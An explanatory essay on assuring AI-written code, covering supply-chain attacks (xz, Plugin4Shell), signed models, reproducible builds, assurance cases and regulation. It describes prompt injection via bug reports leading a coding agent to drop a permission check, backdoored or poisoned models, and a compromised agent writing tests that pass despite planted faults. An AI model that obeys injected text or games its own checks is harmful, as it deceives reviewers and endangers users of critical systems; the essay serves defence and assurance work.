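In 2024, some users of xz Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, received a backdoor with a valid signature. A developer using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. Tan created and signed the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a build script that wasn't in the public repository. The script extracted the backdoor from files disguised as test data. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins had become slightly slower.

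A signature check would have correctly confirmed that the archives came from Tan and had not been altered in transit, but it would not have exposed the attack because Tan was the attacker.

An attacker can also take over an honest publisher's identity. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. The attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package. The attacker later released a worm that spread to about 100 of the affected company's repositories and poisoned a package published under that company's name. Customers who checked only the publisher's name would have seen nothing wrong.

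### What the SLSA levels prevent

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is a framework for judging how well a software producer protects its code and builds. It began at Google, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. Version 1.2, published in November 2025, has a build track and a source track, which a project can follow separately:

| Level | What the producer has to do | What this helps prevent |
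|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Publish a record of how it built the package | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong source, but not deliberate forgery |
| Build 2 | Build on a hosted service that signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build 3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build, including by someone with a stolen developer account |
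| Source 1 | Keep the code under version control | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source 2 | Preserve the history of important branches and issue records for new versions | Unnoticed rewriting of the project's history |
| Source 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, for instance that tests must pass | Changes that skip those rules |
| Source 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to each change | A harmful change by one insider or one stolen account |

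Build level 2 could have stopped the LiteLLM attack for users who required it. TeamPCP had the credentials to publish packages, but the malicious code wasn't in LiteLLM's public source, so they would have lacked a valid record of a build from that source. The xz attack would also have been harder if users had accepted only archives that a build service made from the repository. But Tan could then have added the script to the repository openly. Even at source level 4, Tan would have been one of the two trusted people and would have needed to persuade only one more.

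The SLSA levels do not measure code quality, so a package can meet every requirement on both tracks even if a coding agent left out a permission check. A package at build level 3 can also contain dependencies that have no build record.

### What a record of an agent's commit would need

When a team commits the session fix to its repository, git records an author, a time, a message, and a hash that covers the project's files and history. A developer can also sign the commit. SLSA doesn't require a record of which model wrote the change or what the model had read.

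The usual sign that an AI system helped write code is a line in the commit message naming it as co-author. The line is ordinary text that a developer can delete, and it can be wrong. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that Microsoft's code editor added it even for developers who had switched off all AI features. Maruccia's *Microsoft made Copilot a co-author on every VS Code project* reports that Microsoft blamed a bug and plans to add the line only to changes made with AI, and only with the user's consent.

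A fuller record would cover everything that shaped the patch:

| Part of the generating system | What to record | What teams usually have today |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weights, and the settings | The vendor's name for the model, which customers can't verify |
| Harness | Its version, a hash of the program, and its permissions | A version number in the session log |
| Instructions | Every instruction file and skill, as the model received it | Git's record of the files that are in the repository |
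| Retrieved text | The bug report, web pages and command output, with hashes and sources | A session log, often on the developer's own machine |
| Packages and plugins | Exact versions and hashes | A file listing package versions and often hashes, with less consistent records for plugins |
| Approvals | Who approved which command or exact version of the patch | The code host's record of who approved the pull request |

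The AGENTS.md instruction file in NVIDIA's attack was outside the project's version history, so git's record would have been accurate but would have omitted the file that caused the damage. The harness therefore has to record what it gave the model as well as what the repository contained.

A session log can supply most of this information, but it is weak evidence if a compromised agent can edit it. Companies are starting to collect these logs centrally. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that GitHub can now send records of Copilot's activity to a separate Microsoft service. Because logs can also contain passwords and customer data, a team could keep the text private and publish only signed hashes. An investigator who later saw the text could confirm that nobody had changed it.

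Approvals are also ambiguous when an agent writes the code. If the developer who requested a change also approves it, only one person has looked at it, even though the record shows the agent as author and the developer as reviewer. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it required someone other than the requesting developer to approve the agent's pull requests.

### Plugin4Shell

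A record is also false if it describes the component a harness requested when the harness received something else. This happened with plugins in four widely used coding agents.

A plugin marketplace can pin a plugin to one version to stop it from changing after review. The owner of a repository can move a version name to different code, so pinning by name isn't enough. *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (Crosley, 2026) describes how TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version names for a component that runs the Trivy scanner. Marketplaces therefore pin plugins by commit hash, a 40-character string that git calculates from the contents of one version.

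On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked git for the pinned version of a plugin but never checked what they received. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. In three of the agents, the attacker could give a branch (a named line of development) the same 40-character name as the pinned hash, and git would choose the branch. Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same effect. The agents then reported that they had installed the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* says one extra line of code fixes the flaw by comparing the hash of the installed files with the pin and stopping if they differ.

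Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach people who already had the plugin. An attacker still needed control of the repository, but AIR had previously found 925 skills that others had taken over from their original maintainers.

The vendors responded differently:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, which it released in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes.
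- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its report. Its subsidiary GitHub replied that its site blocks branch names that look like commit hashes, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites.
- Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't have this pinning system.

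AIR benefits from the publicity because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. But the fixes support its account, particularly OpenAI's fix, which the company describes as verifying plugin versions. GitHub's reply is only a partial answer, since the agent can't rely on a naming rule that other hosts don't enforce.

A session log that copied the pinned hash would have been wrong even if nobody had tampered with the log. To be reliable, the log has to contain a hash that the harness calculated from the files it loaded. Signing the plugin would have helped only if the agent had checked the signature on those same files. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that the market for agent extensions grew without the signing and build records that open-source package registries had spent years developing.

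### Signed models and attested inference

A publisher can sign a model much as Ramey signs Bash. It calculates a hash for each file of weights and signs the list, so a user can tell whether anyone has altered the model since. The signature doesn't show what the model learned. If someone poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the weights, the signature is still valid.

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI systems, including the model, its training data and the model it was adapted from. Complete lists would help a team find every project that used a dataset later found to be poisoned. But vendors of commercial models rarely describe their training data in such detail, and outsiders can't confirm from the weights that a list is complete.

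A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights and so has nothing to hash. Attested inference addresses this with processors that can run a program in protected memory, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker certified. If that program also hashes the weights, the input and the output, the customer can receive a signed statement that:

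y = M(x)

Here M is the model with the stated hash, x is the input and y is the output. The customer has to trust the chip, its maker and the program that calculated the hashes. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from such machines and forge the machines' statements. The researchers needed physical access to the machines, which a cloud provider's staff might have.

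A mathematical proof of the same statement would remove the need to trust the chip. A method called zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) can produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, but proving a single run takes up to 15 minutes. A coding agent calls its model dozens of times for one task, and that model is usually much larger.

Suppose the session fix comes with all three records, and all are correct. The weights match the publisher's signature, the bill of materials is complete, and the hardware confirms that y = M(x). The input x consists of the developer's request, the source code and the bug report. Suppose also that an attacker put an instruction in the bug report to leave out the permission check, and the model followed it. The records would still be correct, because the genuine model did produce the patch y from x, but the patch would be insecure.

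The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire attack also left the models themselves unchanged, so signatures on their weights would presumably have passed.

Once someone discovers an injection, the team can still use records of the input to find every other patch written by an agent that read the same text.

### Reproducible builds

A signed build record can be false if an attacker controls the machine that creates it. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. The attackers' malware replaced one source file during the build, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

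Reproducible builds let other people check for this kind of tampering. Anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. If several organisations build the program on their own machines and one hash differs from the rest, something is wrong with at least one of the builds. A clean rebuild of SolarWinds' program would not have matched the signed one. Making builds reproducible takes work, because compilers often insert the time or a folder name into their output. But Debian, a large Linux distribution, can already reproduce most of its packages.

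Matching builds don't show that the source is harmless. They also don't expose Thompson's compiler attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, since every build will contain the same backdoor.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler published an answer to Thompson's attack in 2005 and a formal proof of it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, tests a compiler by using a different one. Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from source code s. To test whether compiler A matches its published source s, a defender needs an unrelated compiler T and does the following:

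1. Confirm that A reproduces itself from its source, so that A(s) = A.
2. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler to get X = T(s).
3. Compile the source again with the result to get Y = X(s).
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will not look like A, because T translates code differently. But if A is a faithful build of s, then X and A both do what s describes. They must produce the same output from the same input, so Y will equal A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y will differ from A, because neither T nor the source added the backdoor to Y.

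T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would also have to compromise T in a way that reproduced the same backdoor in A's successor. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption.

A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s. The method also requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.

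### Repeating what a language model did

Language models usually fail that last requirement. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks among them at random. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the output may still vary because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, standard computer arithmetic gives two answers to the same sum:

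(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, which can change the result slightly and lead the model to pick a different token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times with random token selection turned off and got 80 different answers. After its researchers rewrote the calculations to use a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

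A vendor could therefore make its model's output reproducible. Someone with the weights and a complete session log could then rerun each step and confirm that this model, given this input, wrote this patch. For a closed model, only the vendor or someone it trusts with the weights could do this. A rerun would establish the same fact as attested inference, that y = M(x). If the input contained an injection or the weights contained a backdoor, the rerun would reproduce any harmful code that resulted.

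Rebuilding the weights from the training data would be more useful, since it could show whether the vendor had used the data it listed. But a rebuild would cost about as much as the original training, and the vendor would have to share its data and make the whole training process repeatable. Even then, poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model.

### Two honest models, two different patches

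Diverse double-compiling is even harder to transfer to language models. It works because the source code determines what an uncompromised compiler must do, so compiling twice removes the differences between uncompromised compilers. A request to fix a bug determines much less. Two uncompromised models might store the session data differently, edit different files, or differ on whether the mobile app counts as an old device. A difference between their patches therefore doesn't indicate that either model is compromised, and no further step makes the patches converge. Agents that rewrite their own harnesses have the same problem. An uncontaminated agent given the same starting point would probably produce a different harness, so a bit-by-bit comparison would fail even without contamination.

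Agreement is weak evidence too. Models often make the same mistakes, and if both read the same poisoned bug report, both may follow it.

A team can still compare what the two patches do. It would give the same task to an unrelated model, ideally with a bug description written by a person instead of the original report. It would then run both versions on the same requests and have someone examine every difference. If one version lets a user end another user's session and the other doesn't, the comparison reveals the missing permission check even if no one wrote a rule for it. This works only if the requests include that case and at least one of the models wrote the check.

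The original methods still apply to most of the software around the model. A team can require reproducible builds for the harness, the test tools and the proof checker, and it can test the compiler with Wheeler's method.

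## What assurance would be enough for code and decisions with serious consequences

Scans, reviews, proofs, sandboxes and signed records each support a limited conclusion. An engineer deciding whether AI-written code may control physical equipment needs to know whether these conclusions together justify that use. Industries where failures can kill people have long set out such reasoning in an assurance case. As Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) explain in *Security-Informed Safety*, military systems, railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms all need an explicit case for their safety.

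### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that every step should be deductive where possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. A case that addresses five hazards therefore also needs evidence that there are no others.

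A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. Some defeaters contradict a claim, and others show that the evidence for it is too weak or irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that checked its method of judging test results on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed, that check gives no information about the new ones.

Good evidence has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, uses c for the claim and e for the evidence:

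[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way. Here is the measure for the claim that a piece of control code is safe, with invented probabilities of passing two sets of tests:

| Tests | Safe code passes | Code with an accidental fault passes | Weight | Code with a planted fault passes | Weight |
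|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 95% | 50% | 0.31 | 95% | 0 |
| Written by engineers and hidden from the agent | 95% | 20% | 0.65 | 60% | 0.23 |

If an attacker may control the agent, the agent's own tests carry no weight as evidence, because it can write tests that pass despite the planted fault. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers, but a rough judgement would lead to the same conclusion here.

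### A valve in a water plant

Suppose a coding agent writes the code that controls a valve adding chlorine solution to drinking water. Too much chlorine is harmful, and too little leaves bacteria alive. The plant's engineers require the chlorine level to stay between 0.5 and 4 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The code reads a sensor and adjusts the valve to keep the level near 1 mg/L.

The plant also has protection that doesn't depend on the logic. A restrictor, which is a narrow fitting in the chlorine pipe, limits the flow even when the valve is fully open. A second sensor is wired separately to a shut-off valve and to the pumps that supply customers. If the chlorine level approaches either limit, this system stops both the chlorine and the pumps, because stopping only the chlorine would send customers untreated water. Customers then draw on a storage tank.

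The most chlorine that the restrictor lets through is:

added chlorine = solution flow × solution strength / water flow

The restrictor allows 40 litres an hour of a 20,000 mg/L solution into 200,000 litres of water an hour, which gives a maximum dose of 4 mg/L. If the water flow falls by half, the maximum rises to 8 mg/L. The restrictor is therefore enough only at full flow, and the second sensor has to cover lower flows.

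The top claim might be that, over the next year, the AI-written logic won't cause the plant to supply water outside the limits. The case for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | If an attacker controlled the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover every way the valve could cause harm | The engineers' hazard analysis | A missed hazard, such as a delivery of stronger solution | Survives if the agent had no part in the analysis |
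| 2. The logic meets the requirements | Tests, scans, reviews and a proof | A fault that every check misses | The agent's tests and explanations lose their weight. A proof survives for the property it covers, if engineers wrote the specification and the checker is sound |
| 3. The controller runs the logic that the team checked | A hash read back from the controller and a signed build record | A swapped file or a compromised compiler | Survives if the agent couldn't reach the build tools, signing key or controller |
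| 4. The protection works even if the logic is wrong | Flow measurements on the restrictor, and shut-off tests with too much and too little chlorine | A shared sensor, or a bypass left on after maintenance | Survives if the agent can't change the protection or its settings |
| 5. The other claims stay true | New checks after any change to the logic, the agent or the plant | A change that nobody recorded | Survives if the agent can't edit the records |

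The team can establish the top claim in two ways. Claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 would show that the logic is safe, while claims 1, 4 and 5 would show that the water stays within the limits whatever the logic does. A compromised agent weakens claim 2 the most, so the case then depends mainly on the protection.

Suppose the logic makes a dangerous error in one year out of 100, and the protection fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the yearly risk is:

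1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

If an attacker wrote the logic, a dangerous error is close to certain, and the risk rises to about 1 in 1,000. Even that figure is too low, because an attacker doesn't act at random. The attacker could write the logic to cause the error only when technicians had switched off the protection for maintenance, or to trigger the protection repeatedly until it failed.

An attacker may also target the protection itself. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) concludes from the first reported attack on such a system that a safety argument can become invalid without security measures. For the water plant, this favours a restrictor and fixed wiring over a second networked computer.

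The part of the case that survives covers only the quality of the water. Malicious logic could still trigger the shut-off every morning until the storage tank was empty. A plant that serves a hospital would also need to show that safe water keeps flowing, and the shut-off system provides no evidence of that.

### A draft case for a robot maker

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They drafted a case for a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and which would use an agent to write its product code. The case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, including any death, over the next three months.

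The part they developed fully covers an agent that secretly pursues its own aims, and they leave harm from human malice to a separate case. Much of it should still apply to an agent under an attacker's control, because the adversary they assume is so capable. That adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many pull requests, but it can't change the environment that runs the checks.

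The argument relies mainly on two safeguards. Physical limits on the robot, which AI-written code can't override, are meant to prevent harm from faulty code, and several separate checks are meant to catch such code before the company merges it. Barrett and colleagues don't rely on anything the agent writes, including tests and code comments, until someone has independently confirmed it. They don't count a scanner as a separate check if the agent helped write it. Reviewers first read each change without the agent's explanation. To measure how well the checks work, the company would plant attacks spread over two to five pull requests and count how many it detects.

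Nearly all of this evidence is still "to be gathered", and nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything. Barrett and colleagues present the draft as a reason to fund more work, not to deploy the agent. They also note that suppliers of safety components normally tell customers under what conditions a component is safe and how it can fail. AI vendors don't provide this information, so each customer has to build the argument alone.

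### How safety standards treat tools that write code

Engineers already use software that writes software, such as compilers and code generators. Safety standards may require them to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for its use. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* compares three of these standards:

| Standard | Field | How it sorts tools |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Aviation | Five qualification levels, TQL-1 to TQL-5. The strictest applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical software |
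| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | Three classes, for tools that can't affect the program (a text editor), tools that can only miss a fault (a test tool), and tools that can introduce one (a compiler) |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Three confidence levels, TCL1 to TCL3, based on what an error could do and how likely the team is to catch it |

Under ISO 26262, a tool has an impact if an error in it could put a safety-relevant fault into the product or stop the team from finding one, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*. That covers a coding agent, and an AI reviewer too. The team then judges how likely it is to prevent or detect such an error:

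| | High chance of detection | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool has no impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool has an impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* says that a tool at TCL1 does not need formal qualification, but tools at the other two levels do.

Suppose a car maker uses a coding agent to write part of a braking system. If its engineers read every line and test the result on real hardware against their own requirements, they might judge that they would catch almost any error, which would put the agent at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1). If they only glance at the code before merging it, the agent is at TCL3, and the company must qualify it, for example by running it on test cases or assessing how the vendor developed it. The rule lets a company put its effort into either the tool or the later checks, which is sensible for tools whose errors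 are accidental.

### Faulty tools and attacked tools

*Security Informed Safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, distinguishes safety, which concerns unintentional harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. Tool qualification belongs to safety. Teams using the ISO 26262 table normally judge the chance of detecting errors that a tool makes by accident, but an attacker can choose errors that the team's checks miss. The same agent, with the same checks, could therefore deserve TCL1 for accidental errors and TCL3 for planted ones.

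Formal qualification doesn't establish that an agent will behave safely under attack, because the test cases show how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. A model with a backdoor passes unless the tests happen to include the trigger, and a prompt injection may not arrive until months after the tests. Vendors also update their models often, and each update could make the old results out of date.

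Safety standards already required engineers to justify their trust in tools, but Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2013 that engineers now also had to consider tools that insert malicious code or deliberately hide their findings. Attackers can also make supposedly independent protections fail together, and they become more capable over a product's lifetime. A claim that was true at installation may therefore become false even if nobody changes the product.

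Security standards require a team to think about the attacker. IEC 62443, the main series for industrial control systems, has four security levels, which range from casual or accidental misuse to skilled attackers with extensive resources. But a team can't learn from its chosen level how likely its reviewers are to find a fault that such an attacker has hidden. Until recently, there was also little guidance on how to structure the argument when one assurance case covers both safety and security. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework to address this.

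A team could adapt the ISO 26262 rule by rating detection twice, once for accidental errors and once for an attacker who knows the checks, and using the lower rating. On current evidence, scanners and AI reviewers would get a low rating against such an attacker. A proof could get a high rating for the property it covers.

Proof may also help AI-written code gain certification. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the aviation, industrial and car standards offer no path to certification for code that an AI system writes from plain-language requests with minimal review. In their method, a language model writes Java code, ordinary software translates it into mathematical models, and three verifiers check those models. The language model then corrects whatever fails. All 15 runs on three robot controllers ended with verified code, while none of 30 single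 attempts without this feedback did.

Wei and colleagues describe the result as a step toward certification. The method adds the translation software to the components that must be trusted, and people still had to prepare the requirements. One of the three programs, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, had 51 requirements for 613 lines of code.

### Decisions that take effect at once

A team can examine code for as long as it likes before running it, but an AI system's decision may take effect before anyone has looked at it, and a choice that was right can become wrong within hours. The team therefore has to settle in advance what the system may decide and how much harm a bad decision could do.

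| Decision | When it takes effect | What the team can't undo | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a change | When the new version is released, often automatically | Data that the new version deleted or leaked | A separate service merges only after independent checks |
| Choose a dependency | During installation | The theft of keys from the machine | Approved packages only, with a delay for new versions |
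| Change the chlorine setpoint (the level the logic aims for) | Within minutes | The delivery of badly treated water | A fixed range and a maximum change per hour |

Merging is the easiest of these decisions to control, because the code can wait for checks. After a confirmed attack, the robot maker in the draft case would suspend the agent and withdraw its code from all future builds. Barrett and colleagues concede that this leaves a gap between the merge and the discovery of the attack. Robots already sold might still run the code.

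Waiting a few days before accepting a new version of a dependency would have avoided the short-lived malicious releases of LiteLLM, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. Someone must therefore be able to make exceptions, and an attacker can try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix.

The water plant could let an AI system set the chlorine target only between 0.8 and 1.5 mg/L, and move it by at most 0.1 mg/L an hour. A controller that the AI system can't change would have to enforce both limits. A compromised system could still do some damage within these limits, for instance by moving the target up and down all day to wear out the valve. Like any specification, they cover only the harms the engineers thought of.

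Human approval is useful for decisions that can wait, provided the person has information that didn't come from the AI system. While the Stuxnet malware was damaging centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, it replayed recordings of normal readings to hide the damage from the operators. An operator who approves a new chlorine target should therefore check the second sensor, not only the AI system's explanation. To limit prompt fatigue, the water plant can let small changes through automatically and ask the operator to approve only the larger ones.

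### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can also let a complicated controller run the equipment while a simple one stands by. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea, called the Simplex architecture. A monitor watches the equipment and switches to the simple controller before the equipment reaches a state it couldn't recover from. The engineers need to trust the simple controller, the monitor, and the sensors and switch those parts rely on, but not the complicated controller.

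The water plant's simple controller could add chlorine in fixed proportion to the water flow. It would use more chlorine than cleverer logic would, but engineers could write it in a few lines and verify it. It would also keep the water flowing, which the shut-off system can't do.

The monitor has to switch early enough:

switching level = upper limit − (fastest possible rise × delay)

If the chlorine level can rise by 0.2 mg/L a minute and the system needs five minutes to measure and correct the rise, the monitor has to switch at 4 − (0.2 × 5) = 3 mg/L. The fastest rate of rise should come from the restrictor's size and the lowest water flow. Past records would be unreliable because malicious logic could open the valve faster than normal logic ever had. A similar calculation applies to the lower limit.

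The underwater vehicle's safety controller also has this role, since it overrides the operator's commands to avoid a collision. The method suits equipment with a few measurable quantities and a safe fallback. It helps less with a web application that shows one customer's data to another, because there may be no warning sign to measure and no controller can undo the disclosure.

### What the law and official guidance require

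The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must give a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026.

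From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess whether its product meets the rules, declare that it does and add the CE mark. For most products, the manufacturer can make this assessment itself. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Products already on the market by December 2027 are generally exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duty still covers them, even after the manufacturer stops supporting them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

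The manufacturer has these duties whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. But the Act covers products companies supply to others, so it would apply to the controller the water plant buys and probably not to logic the plant writes for its own use. Drinking-water suppliers also have security duties under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on secure development for generative AI in July 2024, as Special Publication 800-218A. It adds practices for AI models, such as checking training data for tampering and protecting model weights, to NIST's general framework for secure software. NIST doesn't distinguish AI-written code from human-written code in the guidance, because it assumes developers will check all code before using it. The guidance helps an agent's vendor protect the model, but gives the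 agent's users no special test for the code it writes.

The official guidance closest to the valve example is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable and can invent information.

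CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI system updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points where a person has to step in. They also advise operators to keep the ability to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to send data out of the plant's network to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to that network.

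All of this guidance is voluntary, and most of it concerns AI systems that work inside a plant. An agent that drafts valve logic in an office, for engineers to check and install, makes no safety decision in that sense. But the guidance includes little on how the engineers should check the draft.

### Is agentic AI unfit for safety-critical use?

The AI Now Institute takes a much stricter view, describing agentic AI as "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains" because current models are prone to prompt injection. After its Friendly Fire attack, it advised organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also opposes using an agent that reads untrusted data to inform safety-critical decisions, even if the agent cannot run commands.

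AI companies are promoting agents for defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* mentions Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak and Patch the Planet among the efforts to automate security reviews and repairs. There is a serious case for such programmes. Attackers can use similar models to search the same software, so they may find vulnerabilities that defenders miss. AI reviewers have also found many faults in code that established projects had merged.

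Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, a company that sells AI security products, told the magazine that he agrees with AI Now about the weakness in the models but not about its consequences for defence. In his view, the danger comes from giving a single process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He recommends separating these and placing stronger controls on the agent while it runs.

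AI Now's argument is convincing against agents that act directly on critical systems, and the official guidance supports the same conclusion. It is less convincing as a case against all use of an agent's output, because some outputs are easy to check without trusting the agent. If an agent reports a vulnerability and supplies an input that triggers it, an engineer can try the input on an isolated machine. A proposed repair is harder to check, since it may contain a new fault. A report that the agent found no vulnerabilities gives the engineer nothing to try, and a compromised agent could produce the same report.
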